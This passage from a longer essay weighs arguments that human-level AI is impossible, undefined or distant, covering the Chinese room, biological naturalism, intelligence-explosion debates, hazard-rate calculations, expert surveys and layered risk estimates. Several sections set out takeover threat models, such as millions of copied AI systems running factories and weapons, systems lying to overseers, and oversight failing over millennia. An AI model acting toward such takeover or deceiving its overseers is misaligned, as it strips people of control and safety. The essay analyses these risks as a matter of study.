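Schlereth's summary of his second paper, *AGI is Mathematically Impossible 2*, describes problems where extreme outcomes are so common that new information increases uncertainty instead of reducing it. In standard information theory, learning something can't on average make anyone less certain about a fixed question, so Schlereth needs questions whose possible answers keep multiplying as people learn more. Such questions may well exist, but he would have to show that people handle them in a way that machines can't copy.

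### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

A more careful paper, *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar 2026), concludes that general intelligence is undefined, not impossible. Majumdar argues that nobody can call an agent generally intelligent without specifying a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score the results, and what resources the agent may use. An agent can qualify as generally intelligent under one mix of tasks but not another. Majumdar therefore calls it a category error to predict when AGI will arrive without saying which tasks count.

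Majumdar objects that "human-level" is too vague, since people differ enormously and are good only at a narrow range of tasks. This is a fair criticism of a lot of imprecise discussion, but forecasters can meet it by naming the tasks. They could ask when machines will be able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people were paid for in 2026, in the same proportions and at no greater cost. The boundary of "human-level" is fuzzy, but a machine that did all of that work would be well past it.

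He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make an agent lose its general intelligence. His proof adds more and more of some task that the agent fails. But the size of the change needed depends on how far the agent's failure rate is below the maximum the definition allows. If the agent fails 1 percent of tasks and the definition allows 5 percent, the mix has to change by at least 4 percentage points.

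Another of Majumdar's theorems is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is generally intelligent. He infers that an AI can't safely rely on certifying its own successors as it improves itself. It could still test them and keep the ones that perform better, much as developers do now. Majumdar adds that none of this is an argument against progress in AI. It isn't an argument against the risk either, because an AI could be dangerous even if no one can certify that it is generally intelligent.

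### What ten thousand years would do to an exponential barrier

Suppose, though, that building human-level AI really did take 2^*n* steps, where *n* is some measure of the size of the task. With *T* steps available, the largest task that anyone could finish has size log₂ *T*. Ten thousand times as much time would add

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3

to that size. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second could finish a task of size 84 in a year. After ten thousand years of non-stop work it would have got to 97. By contrast, if the task took *n*³ steps, the same extra time would multiply the manageable size by about 21.

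Better hardware would also help only a little. Making the computer a million times faster adds only about 20 to the size of the problem it can solve. If every one of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were one of these faster computers, together they could solve a problem of size 363 in ten thousand years. So if building human-level AI were a problem of size 1,000, no delay that matters to anyone would bring it within reach. A proof of this would be an excellent reason to dismiss the risk, and it would be just as valid in ten thousand years as it is today.

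But exponential running time doesn't by itself establish such a barrier. If the running time were 2^(*n*/100), ten thousand times as much time would increase the largest solvable problem size, *n*, by about 1,300, which could easily be enough. And if only the worst cases take exponential time, researchers could spend the ten thousand years looking for structure in the case they care about, instead of waiting for a blind search to finish.

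Evolution must have benefited from structure of this kind. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possibilities, so there are 2^(6 billion) sequences of that length. Even if 10^50 organisms had lived on Earth, which is surely far too many, a blind search that tried one sequence per organism could have covered all the possibilities only for a genome of about 83 letters. Such a search should not have produced human brains. Evolution produced them because it kept what worked and varied it.

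Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution had an easier job because it had no target to match, whereas Ingenia has to match human behaviour. That's true, but human-level AI doesn't have to match human behaviour either, as long as it can do the work. A better reply is that evolution may have needed enormous luck, a possibility Chalmers admits. People could only find themselves on a planet where intelligent life had evolved, so the fact that it evolved here doesn't show that it was likely to. Anyone who believes in a true exponential barrier has to rely on that kind of luck, and even then engineers could learn from the brains evolution produced.

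## Arguments that would leave the risk standing: no understanding, or no intelligence beyond the human level

A proof that building human-level AI takes exponential time could be a good reason to stop worrying about it. Two other claims of impossibility are at least as popular, but they wouldn't remove the danger even if true. One is that no machine can ever really understand or experience anything. The other is that machines can never become much more intelligent than people.

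### The Chinese room

Searle used his Chinese room argument against claims about a program by the Yale researcher Roger Schank, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. He didn't eat the hamburger, but a reader has to infer that. Some researchers claimed that a program that could answer questions like this literally understood the stories. Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand, in Chinese, with rules that identify the symbols only by their shapes. He would give perfect answers without knowing that any of the symbols meant "hamburger". A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

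The general argument behind the example is about syntax, the form of symbols, and semantics, their meaning:

1. A program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have thoughts with meaning, which are about things such as hamburgers.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form isn't enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program isn't enough to have a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third step. The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system he is part of, including the rule book and the scratch paper, does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

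An example from the philosopher David Cole weakens this answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Cole imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and opinions, the Korean answers express another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If there are minds here, there are two of them, and neither is the man who follows the rules. So his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nobody in the room understands it. Cole hasn't shown that somebody does, but Searle needed to rule out that possibility.

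In the robot reply, critics suggest giving the computer cameras and limbs, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with actual hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. He gives a similar answer to people who propose simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker. He argues that a man could do that by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

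Searle calls the brain a machine, and he accepts that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would have a mind, even if it weren't alive. He denies only that a machine could get a mind just by running the right program.

### Life and causal structure

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a current version of this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He is mainly interested in consciousness, meaning whether it feels like anything to be a particular system. He uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

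Seth begins with the difference between brains and computers. The same software can run on many different machines, but in a brain it is hard to separate what the cells do from what they are. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a silicon part that did exactly the same job would need a metabolism too. Seth also thinks that the brain's main task is to keep the body alive, by constantly predicting and regulating things like heart rate and blood oxygen. He suggests that moods, emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from these predictions. Computers don't have to keep themselves alive. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and he argues that simulating the body's regulation likewise wouldn't produce these feelings.

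In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for a wider audience, Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that most of his colleagues disagree with him. The comparison with a simulated rainstorm, which makes nothing wet, supports his case only if consciousness is more like wetness than like arithmetic, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers really does add them. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

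Integrated information theory gives a different reason for denying that computers are conscious. Its proponents start from what they take to be the essential features of any experience and derive a measure, Φ, of how far a system's parts form a single web of causes and effects. Φ depends on how the parts are connected as well as on what the system does. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three networks, each with three on-off units, that compute the same function and go through the same overall states but differ in Φ because their units are wired differently.

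Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude from this theory that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even if they behaved exactly as we do or ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a simple example worked out by the theory's supporters, in which an ordinary computer simulates a small integrated system. The computer's own causal structure is fundamentally different from that of the system it simulates, whatever software it runs. The theory does allow for conscious machines, though. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with the right physical connections would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

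### Why a machine doesn't need a mind to be dangerous

All of these views allow for competent computers. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and Tononi and Koch assume a computer that behaves just like us. If they are right, people could build a machine with every human ability and no experience.

Still, some of the arguments for AI risk sound as if they were about minds. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out the best-known one, which comes from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It has three premises:

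1. Self-improving AI will rapidly become far more intelligent than people.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, so very different systems would try to get them.

A follower of Searle could object that a program has no goals, because it has no thoughts about anything. But the argument works just as well if having a goal only means selecting actions that tend to bring about some outcome, and selecting different ones when something gets in the way. A chess program does this when it answers an unexpected move and still beats its opponent, whether or not it wants anything.

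In Searle's own robot example, the man inside doesn't know that his symbols move the robot's arms, but the arms move anyway. If the rules he follows led the robot to assemble a bomb, the bomb would work even though nobody inside the robot understood what it was for.

A lack of consciousness would matter to the risk if it made machines less capable, which Seth thinks is possible. He treats intelligence as a matter of what a system does, so a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as actual intelligence. But he adds that some forms of intelligence may depend on biological processes that silicon can't reproduce well enough, and that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some of them. That would be a claim about ability, so its defenders would have to name a task that no unconscious machine could do, explain why, and show that a machine couldn't threaten humanity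 without doing it.

### What would still change morally

Whether machines have experiences matters a great deal for other reasons. Seth points out that conscious machines would have moral standing. They might suffer, possibly in enormous numbers, and he thinks creating them would be an ethical disaster. They might also deserve rights, which would make it harder to justify shutting them down. If machines can't feel anything, people can switch them off without wronging them, but may still be reluctant to do it. Seth compares the impression that a chatbot is conscious to an optical illusion that persists even when the viewer knows it is false, and he worries that people will grant rights to machines that don't need them.

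If machines had no experiences, there would be one less objection to controlling them, but losing control of them would be worse. If they replaced humanity, nobody would be left to have a good life, whereas someone might find it consoling if the machines could have good lives.

If Tononi and Koch are right, there is also a new way for humanity to disappear. Some people hope to live forever by uploading their minds into a computer, but on this view even a perfectly faithful upload on a digital computer would experience next to nothing. If everyone eventually chose to upload, all the people copied would be dead, even though the uploads would still tell one another they were glad to have done it.

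### Whether intelligence is one quantity

People who deny that superintelligence is possible often begin by questioning the term itself. Cappelen and colleagues describe the objection that intelligence includes learning, reasoning, language, creativity and other abilities, and that there may be no single scale on which to add these up. If so, "more intelligent than any human" might have no clear meaning, and improving a machine's separate abilities might never produce anything that deserves to be called superintelligence.

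A machine that is better than a person at both languages and geometry is more capable in those two fields, even if there is no obvious way to weigh one skill against the other. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence only requires a machine to be much better than the best humans in practically every field. He also suggests a simpler case, a being that thinks the same thoughts as a person but a trillion times faster. Its intelligence might not be higher on any scale, but it could think for over 30,000 years in the time it takes a person to say "one".

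### Diminishing returns to self-improvement

The more serious objection is that machines could never get that far ahead. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

The AI researcher François Chollet replied in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that research gets harder as it goes on. He simulated a new scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each trying to have as much impact as possible with a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first had an impact of 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246, because the early researchers took the best opportunities.

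Chollet then assumed that the discoveries of a self-improving AI would lose value in the same way. If the first is worth *K* and each later one is worth a fraction *q* of the one before, then however many the AI makes, their total value can't exceed

*K* + *Kq* + *Kq*² + … = *K*/(1 − *q*).

So the AI's progress would slow almost to nothing, unless it got exponentially more computing power. But we can't tell from the mathematics where it would stop. If each discovery is worth 10 percent less than the last, the total approaches ten times the value of the first. If each is worth 1 percent less, it approaches a hundred times. Either limit could be far above the human level. Chollet's figures also don't fall by a constant fraction. The second researcher's impact is 61 percent below the first's, but the third's is only 21 percent below the second's. He also wrote, in August 2012, that AI had made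 slow, linear progress since the 1950s. Shortly afterward, a neural network learned to label the ImageNet photographs and progress sped up.

Chollet has since given a different reason. In a clip from AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says that self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes his view that human intelligence is mostly stored in civilisation, not in individual brains, and that our surroundings now limit us more than our brains do. This is a good argument against the idea that one brilliant machine could conquer the world alone. It's less reassuring about machines that can read everything people have written and exchange results with one another, since they would have a civilisation to draw on too.

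Thorstad, who makes the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion, points out how much growth it would take. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Other things have seemed to grow like this for a while. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to the world's population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. By 2019, however, the United Nations was projecting that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

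Thorstad expects AI to slow down too, partly because good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Companies kept chips improving at a steady rate only by spending far more on research, though Bostrom used that steady rate as evidence that progress gets easier as machines get better. Thorstad adds that improving AI takes energy, minerals and factories, and that transistors can't keep shrinking when they are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

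Chalmers argues that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. He cites Turing, who had only a modest advantage over an average person but designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of a field can't show that the pattern will last. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, yet they didn't invent the computer.

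These are strong reasons to doubt that machines will become a thousand times more intelligent in a year and a half, but much weaker reasons to think their intelligence has a ceiling. Thorstad (2024) says in the published version of the paper that they don't make an explosion physically impossible. He calculates that at 2 percent growth a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, which is hardly an explosion but is short compared with ten thousand years.

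Thorstad's evidence about performance has a similar weakness. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. That steady rise was also enough to take chess programs well past the best human players.

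Diminishing returns don't always stop growth from accelerating, either. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why with a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and *L* the amount of research labour. Then

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β),

where δ is a constant, λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. If *L* stays the same, the percentage growth rate of *A* keeps falling, as Thorstad would expect. But if AI systems do the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same computers. *L* is then *C* × *A*, where *C* is the available computing power, and the equation becomes

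d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises over time even though each idea is harder to find than the last. The model doesn't establish whether λ is greater than β for AI research. Even if it is, each round of improvement takes time, and once developers can't shorten the rounds any further, growth can no longer accelerate towards infinity. Forethought also notes that nothing in this model becomes more intelligent. The software only gets cheaper to run, so the explosion is in the amount of labour.

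### Limits on prediction

Some limits apply to any intelligence, however great. Small errors grow so fast in chaotic systems that even a superintelligence couldn't predict next year's weather, or probably the course of a long war. A machine that foresees everything and plans accordingly is therefore impossible.

But a machine only has to predict better than its opponents, or react faster when its predictions fail. Chaos also makes defense harder, because the defenders would have to predict what the machine might do.

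### A million workers at ten times human speed

A ceiling on intelligence wouldn't limit how fast machines run or how many there are. Each doctor has to be trained separately, but developers can copy a trained AI system as many times as their computers allow.

Suppose machines can match a competent human professional but never exceed one in intelligence, and someone runs a million copies of such a machine at ten times human speed. A person with a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year. A machine can run for all 8,760 hours in a year, and at ten times human speed it does 87,600 hours' worth of work. That is nearly 44 years of full-time work for a person, or a whole career. In a year, the million copies do as much work as nearly 44 million people, more than the number who have jobs in Britain.

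They wouldn't achieve 44 million times as much as one person, because many would duplicate one another's work and some steps can't be sped up. Suppose a project takes people a year, a tenth of which they spend waiting for cells to grow. Workers who think ten times as fast would need about ten weeks, and even infinitely fast ones would need five. But a country whose research took ten weeks instead of a year would still have a huge advantage over its rivals.

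### How human-level systems could threaten humanity

Thorstad thinks rejecting the intelligence explosion helps allay fears of extinction, but only so far as those fears rest on the argument from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Cappelen and colleagues give another argument for the danger that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. They argue that the machines are dangerous because there are so many of them, and they call this danger "supernumerosity", a term they take from Bales and colleagues (2024).

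If human-level systems were cheaper and faster than staff, companies and armies would have an obvious reason to put millions of them in charge of the economy and the weapons. The systems' goals might then conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and people would be trying to control the systems. People would need factories and power stations to resist, but the systems would already be running them. The systems could win without superior intelligence, since human armies have conquered many countries without being more intelligent than the people who lived there.

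A sceptic could fairly reply that the world already contains billions of human-level agents with conflicting goals, and they haven't wiped one another out, so numbers alone don't lead to disaster. But people all need air, food and a tolerable climate, and even conquerors usually want to keep some people alive to tax. Machines might not need any of these things. Copies of one system could also share a flaw and all fail together.

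A ceiling at the human level would still make people safer. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight can work because arbitrarily powerful systems would need arbitrarily reliable safeguards, but a ceiling would limit the systems' power. People could follow the systems' plans and might catch them lying. Suppose the chance of a lasting ban is 50 percent, and the ceiling raises the chances of successful alignment and oversight from 50 to 80 percent each. In the formula Cappelen and colleagues use, the chance of destruction then falls from 12.5 percent to 2 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a ceiling could greatly reduce the risk without removing it.

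### What kind of ceiling would remove the risk

A ceiling on machine intelligence would remove the risk only if it limited what all the world's machines could do together, including what people might use them for, and not just how clever each machine could be. The ceiling would also have to be low enough to rule out dangerous abilities in systems below the human level. A system that could design a deadly virus but couldn't hold down an office job would fall short of human-level AI, and a terrorist could still use it.

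The power that human-level systems need could limit how many can run, but a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow human-level intelligence to use little power. If every such system instead needed a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, the world's average generation of about 3,500 gigawatts could run only about 3,500 of them. At normal human speed they would do the work of a small town, and it would be hard to see them taking over the world. If the laws of physics required that much power, people could reasonably stop worrying about armies of such machines.

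## Whether a possible technology must eventually be built

Even if human-level AI is possible, it won't necessarily be built. No law of physics stops anyone from building a full-size copy of the Great Pyramid out of cheese, but nobody should expect to see one, however long they wait. People who accept that human-level AI is possible often add that its arrival is only a matter of time. To support that claim, they have to explain why people will keep trying to build it and why nothing will stop them first.

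### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. The conjecture covers only important capabilities, so it doesn't imply that anyone will ever build a pyramid out of cheese. It is also about capabilities rather than particular devices, so it could still hold if one design for a thinking machine failed and another worked.

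His reason is that progress across many fields makes neglected projects easier. Funding decisions affect when people gain a capability, but better instruments and theories eventually make even an ignored technology easy enough to build with a tiny effort. For example, Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never finished it. About a century later, engineers built the electronic computer ENIAC out of vacuum tubes, which other people had developed for radio and telephones.

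The conjecture would be false if some important capability were permanently infeasible, or if one were feasible but people never developed it, even though other research continued.

Bostrom argues that only a special kind of difficulty could put a technology permanently out of reach. A long series of steps that people can manage one at a time only makes a project slow. A permanent barrier would have to be something like the need for an enormously complex system that fails unless every part is right, and that nobody could build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. AI doesn't seem to be like that, because training a neural network is a kind of trial and error, and the network usually still works if someone changes a few of its numbers. This makes a permanent barrier of this kind less likely, though it doesn't prove that trial and error will lead to human-level AI.

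The essayist Brian Tomasik goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, calling it "nearly inevitable" that digital intelligence will leave humans far behind if technological progress doesn't falter. He appeals to the ecological principle that when two species compete for the same role, the one with even a slight advantage eventually takes over. But that principle describes what happens once both competitors exist, so it can't show that intelligent machines will ever exist. His numerical estimate, made in about 2014, is more cautious, giving human-level AI a roughly 75 percent chance within 300 years, assuming no major disasters.

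### Chappell's minimal argument

The philosopher Richard Chappell uses the phrase "just a matter of time" in a deliberately minimal argument for taking AI risk seriously. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. It is just a matter of time until people develop superintelligence. Nothing rules it out in principle, and nobody should assume that politics or society will prevent it.
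2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should give it at least a 1 percent chance within five years.
3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. Even if progress is slower, people could gradually lose control.
4. People shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of control.
5. So AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

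The urgency comes entirely from the 1 percent chance within five years. Someone who accepts that figure can reject the claim that superintelligence is inevitable and still reach the conclusion. If superintelligence were certain to arrive but only after ten thousand years, this argument would give no reason to hurry.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a critic disputes the 1 percent figure and thinks the chance for any given decade should start far lower. The critic also thinks language models barely raise that chance, because they can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Babbage's machine could do, and engineers took another hundred years to build a general-purpose computer.

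Chappell replies that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when AI's progress has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think it could be close. He suggests that Lovelace should have seen her own time as unusually promising for computing, while still being about 99 percent sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle. This seems right, and a 1 percent chance takes little evidence to justify. The critic's example also doesn't show that a possible machine might never exist, since engineers did eventually build the computer.

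### How small yearly chances add up

Even the critic's low starting figure leads to a high chance in the long run. Suppose the chance of AI arriving is a tenth of a percent per decade, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. If the yearly chance *p* stays the same, the chance that AI arrives within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

because AI fails to arrive only if it fails in every one of those years. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance over ten thousand years is about 63 percent. At 1 in 1,000 it is over 99.99 percent, and at 1 in 100,000 it is just under 10 percent.

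The hazard rate is the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. A constant hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 means an average wait of ten thousand years, but also a chance of about 1 percent that AI arrives in the next century. So people who say that AI is ten thousand years away should say whether they mean an average or a minimum.

But the hazard rate might not stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1 in 1,000 a year and halves every 500 years because researchers lose interest. The chance that AI ever arrives is then only about 51 percent, even if humanity lasts forever. Bostrom similarly argues that a civilisation's cycle of collapse and recovery is certain to end eventually unless the chance of breaking out of it shrinks towards zero fast enough. For AI, growing knowledge should raise the hazard rate, while a loss of interest or a successful ban would lower it.

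### If something else ends humanity first

AI also can't arrive if nobody is left to build it. Let *a* be the hazard rate for the arrival of AI, and *c* the hazard rate for extinction or permanent collapse from any other cause. If both are constant and independent, the chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−(*a*+*c*)*t*). The chance that AI ever arrives is then

∫₀^∞ *a* e^(−(*a*+*c*)*t*) d*t* = *a*/(*a* + *c*).

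If AI is four times as likely as a catastrophe in any given year, it comes first four times out of five.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the same formula for the chance that early humans became able to study their own past before they died out. They mainly want to work out how large the natural risk of extinction could be. If the yearly risk is μ, a species lasts *t* years with probability e^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

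One objection is that only a lucky species could look back and do this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction were common, the lucky species would usually have developed science quickly, so the past they looked back on would be short. In their simplest model, correcting for this luck raises the limit of 1 in 14,000 by a factor of at most about 1.2. The correction could be much larger if science always took nearly 200,000 years to develop, but they find that implausible.

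These limits cover only dangers our ancestors also faced. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that there is a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the next century. That includes a 1 in 10 chance of one caused by AI, which *c* has to exclude. Without it, the risk is a little over 7 percent a century, or about 1 in 1,300 a year. This table shows how much difference the rate makes. The middle column assumes that AI takes exactly ten thousand years, and the last column assumes that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving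 each year.

| Yearly risk of another permanent catastrophe | Chance that humanity lasts ten thousand years | Chance that AI ever arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 49% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,300 | 0.05% | 11.5% |

Natural risks at their likely levels make little difference. But if Ord's rate lasted for ten thousand years, humanity would have only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of surviving until the AI arrived. The chance in the last column is much higher because the AI there can arrive in any year, so it sometimes arrives early.

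Ord doesn't expect the present danger to last that long, because he thinks humanity will either reduce the risk or destroy itself. Bostrom gives several reasons why the risk might fall after the next few centuries. People might settle other planets, they might have survived all the most dangerous inventions, or a superintelligence might be helping them plan. A long delay to AI would remove only the last reason.

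Most disasters also don't belong in *c*. According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from. If civilisation collapses and recovers, AI comes later but the risk remains. A high *c* lowers the risk from AI only because it means something equally terrible is likelier to happen first.

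### Doubt about whether AI is possible

All these calculations assume that AI is possible. If someone gives a probability *q* to its being impossible or permanently infeasible, the chance that it ever arrives becomes

(1 − *q*) × *a*/(*a* + *c*).

So the risk is proportional to the probability that AI is possible. People who think that AI, once built, would have a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity must be at least 99 percent sure that AI is impossible to put the risk at 1 in 1,000 or lower, unless something else is likely to end humanity first.

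The doubt should grow if AI keeps failing to arrive. In the forum discussion, Chappell says that if people haven't achieved superintelligence within a century, he would think it more likely to be unachievable. By Bayes' rule, after *t* years of failed attempts *q* rises to

*q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)e^(−*at*)).

Suppose someone starts with *q* at 10 percent and thinks that AI, if possible, has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving each year. After a century without it, *q* should be about 23 percent, and after 500 years about 94 percent. But if the yearly chance is only 1 in 10,000, a century without AI barely changes *q*. So a century without superintelligence is strong evidence of impossibility only for someone who expected it to arrive fairly soon.

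If AI takes ten thousand years to build, many people before then could have good reason to think it impossible. After 9,900 years of failure, a reasonable person might be nearly certain that nobody would ever build it, even though it was only a century away.

### How many experts say "never"

Some experts have given *q* a high value, although the answers depend heavily on the question. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41 percent of those who answered said never. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people, many of them AI researchers, about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The chance of such machines would never reach 50 percent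 according to 4.1 percent of respondents, and would never reach 90 percent according to 16.5 percent. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society about superintelligence, and a quarter of the 80 who replied said people would never achieve it.

These figures don't form a trend, because the questions were about different things. They also don't show how many experts think AI is impossible. Someone who says the chance will never reach 90 percent may still think AI will probably arrive.

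The later AI Impacts surveys are even less useful for this purpose. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, again assuming that science continued undisrupted. But the researchers combined the answers by fitting each person's forecasts with a curve that approaches 100 percent over time, so the headline results exclude the possibility that machines will never reach that level.

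### The layered estimate

Doubt about whether strong AI is possible concerns only one of the four layers of protection that Cappelen and colleagues consider, which are a technical plateau, a lasting ban, alignment and oversight. They calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the layers before it have failed. They use several imaginary forecasters to show how much the result depends on the numbers. A strong optimist who gives each layer a 90 percent chance of working gets a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction. A pessimist who gives each a 10 percent chance gets 66 percent. An "alignment fan" who gives them 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent, in that order, gets 21.6 percent.

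The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer, but their final answers differ by a factor of 6,561. The method therefore can't be used to estimate the risk without good reasons for the four numbers. It's more useful for showing what a confident dismissal requires. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75 percent chance to keep the risk of destruction to 5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues think each layer has serious enough problems to make the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable.

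Time also weakens some of the layers. People would have to oversee dangerous machines for as long as the machines exist, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that small risks accumulate over thousands of years. If oversight had a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of a disastrous failure within ten thousand years would be 63 percent. Better safety methods could lower the yearly risk, but more powerful machines could raise it again.

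### Whether a ban could last for millennia

A lasting ban would keep *a* near zero even if AI were possible. Cappelen and colleagues describe bans of different breadth. Governments might allow current systems and forbid anything more powerful, but the line would be fuzzy. Governments could also ban machine learning altogether, or even programming languages. Another option is to restrict the specialised chips that developers need to train large models. These chips are scarce and extremely hard to make.

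There are three main obstacles to getting any such ban:

- People don't agree that AI threatens humanity's survival.
- Governments and companies want what AI can do for them. The more the economy depends on it, the harder it becomes to give up.
- Developers are in a race. Even if they all thought AI too dangerous, each would gain by continuing while the others stopped, and everyone would share the risk.

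Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents could overcome some of this resistance. A large accident would be more persuasive than a small one but is less likely. The accident would also have to be clearly an AI system's fault, and hard to blame on human error or a fixable flaw. They cite the airship industry, which didn't survive the *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937, and nuclear power, which became much harder to build after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and nobody has banned cars or the machines that pollute.

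They add that none of these lessons has influenced a technology for a thousand years. The test is rather unfair, because airships and nuclear reactors haven't existed for nearly that long. But the lesson of Three Mile Island may already be fading. Two new reactors started up in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about 45 years after the accident.

The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred have suggested that mass unemployment could be the shock that leads to a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that unrest over automation has usually delayed machines rather than stopped them permanently, and that discontented workers in the United States have little influence on policy in China. They mention one lasting exception in New Jersey, where a law inspired by fears of automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

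A ban is easier to get than to keep. If a ban has a constant chance of failing each year, that chance must be below about 1 in 14,400 for the ban to have an even chance of lasting ten thousand years. A ban with a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years. No government or treaty has a record long enough to show that it can achieve a failure rate as low as 1 in 14,400, and even writing is only about 5,000 years old.

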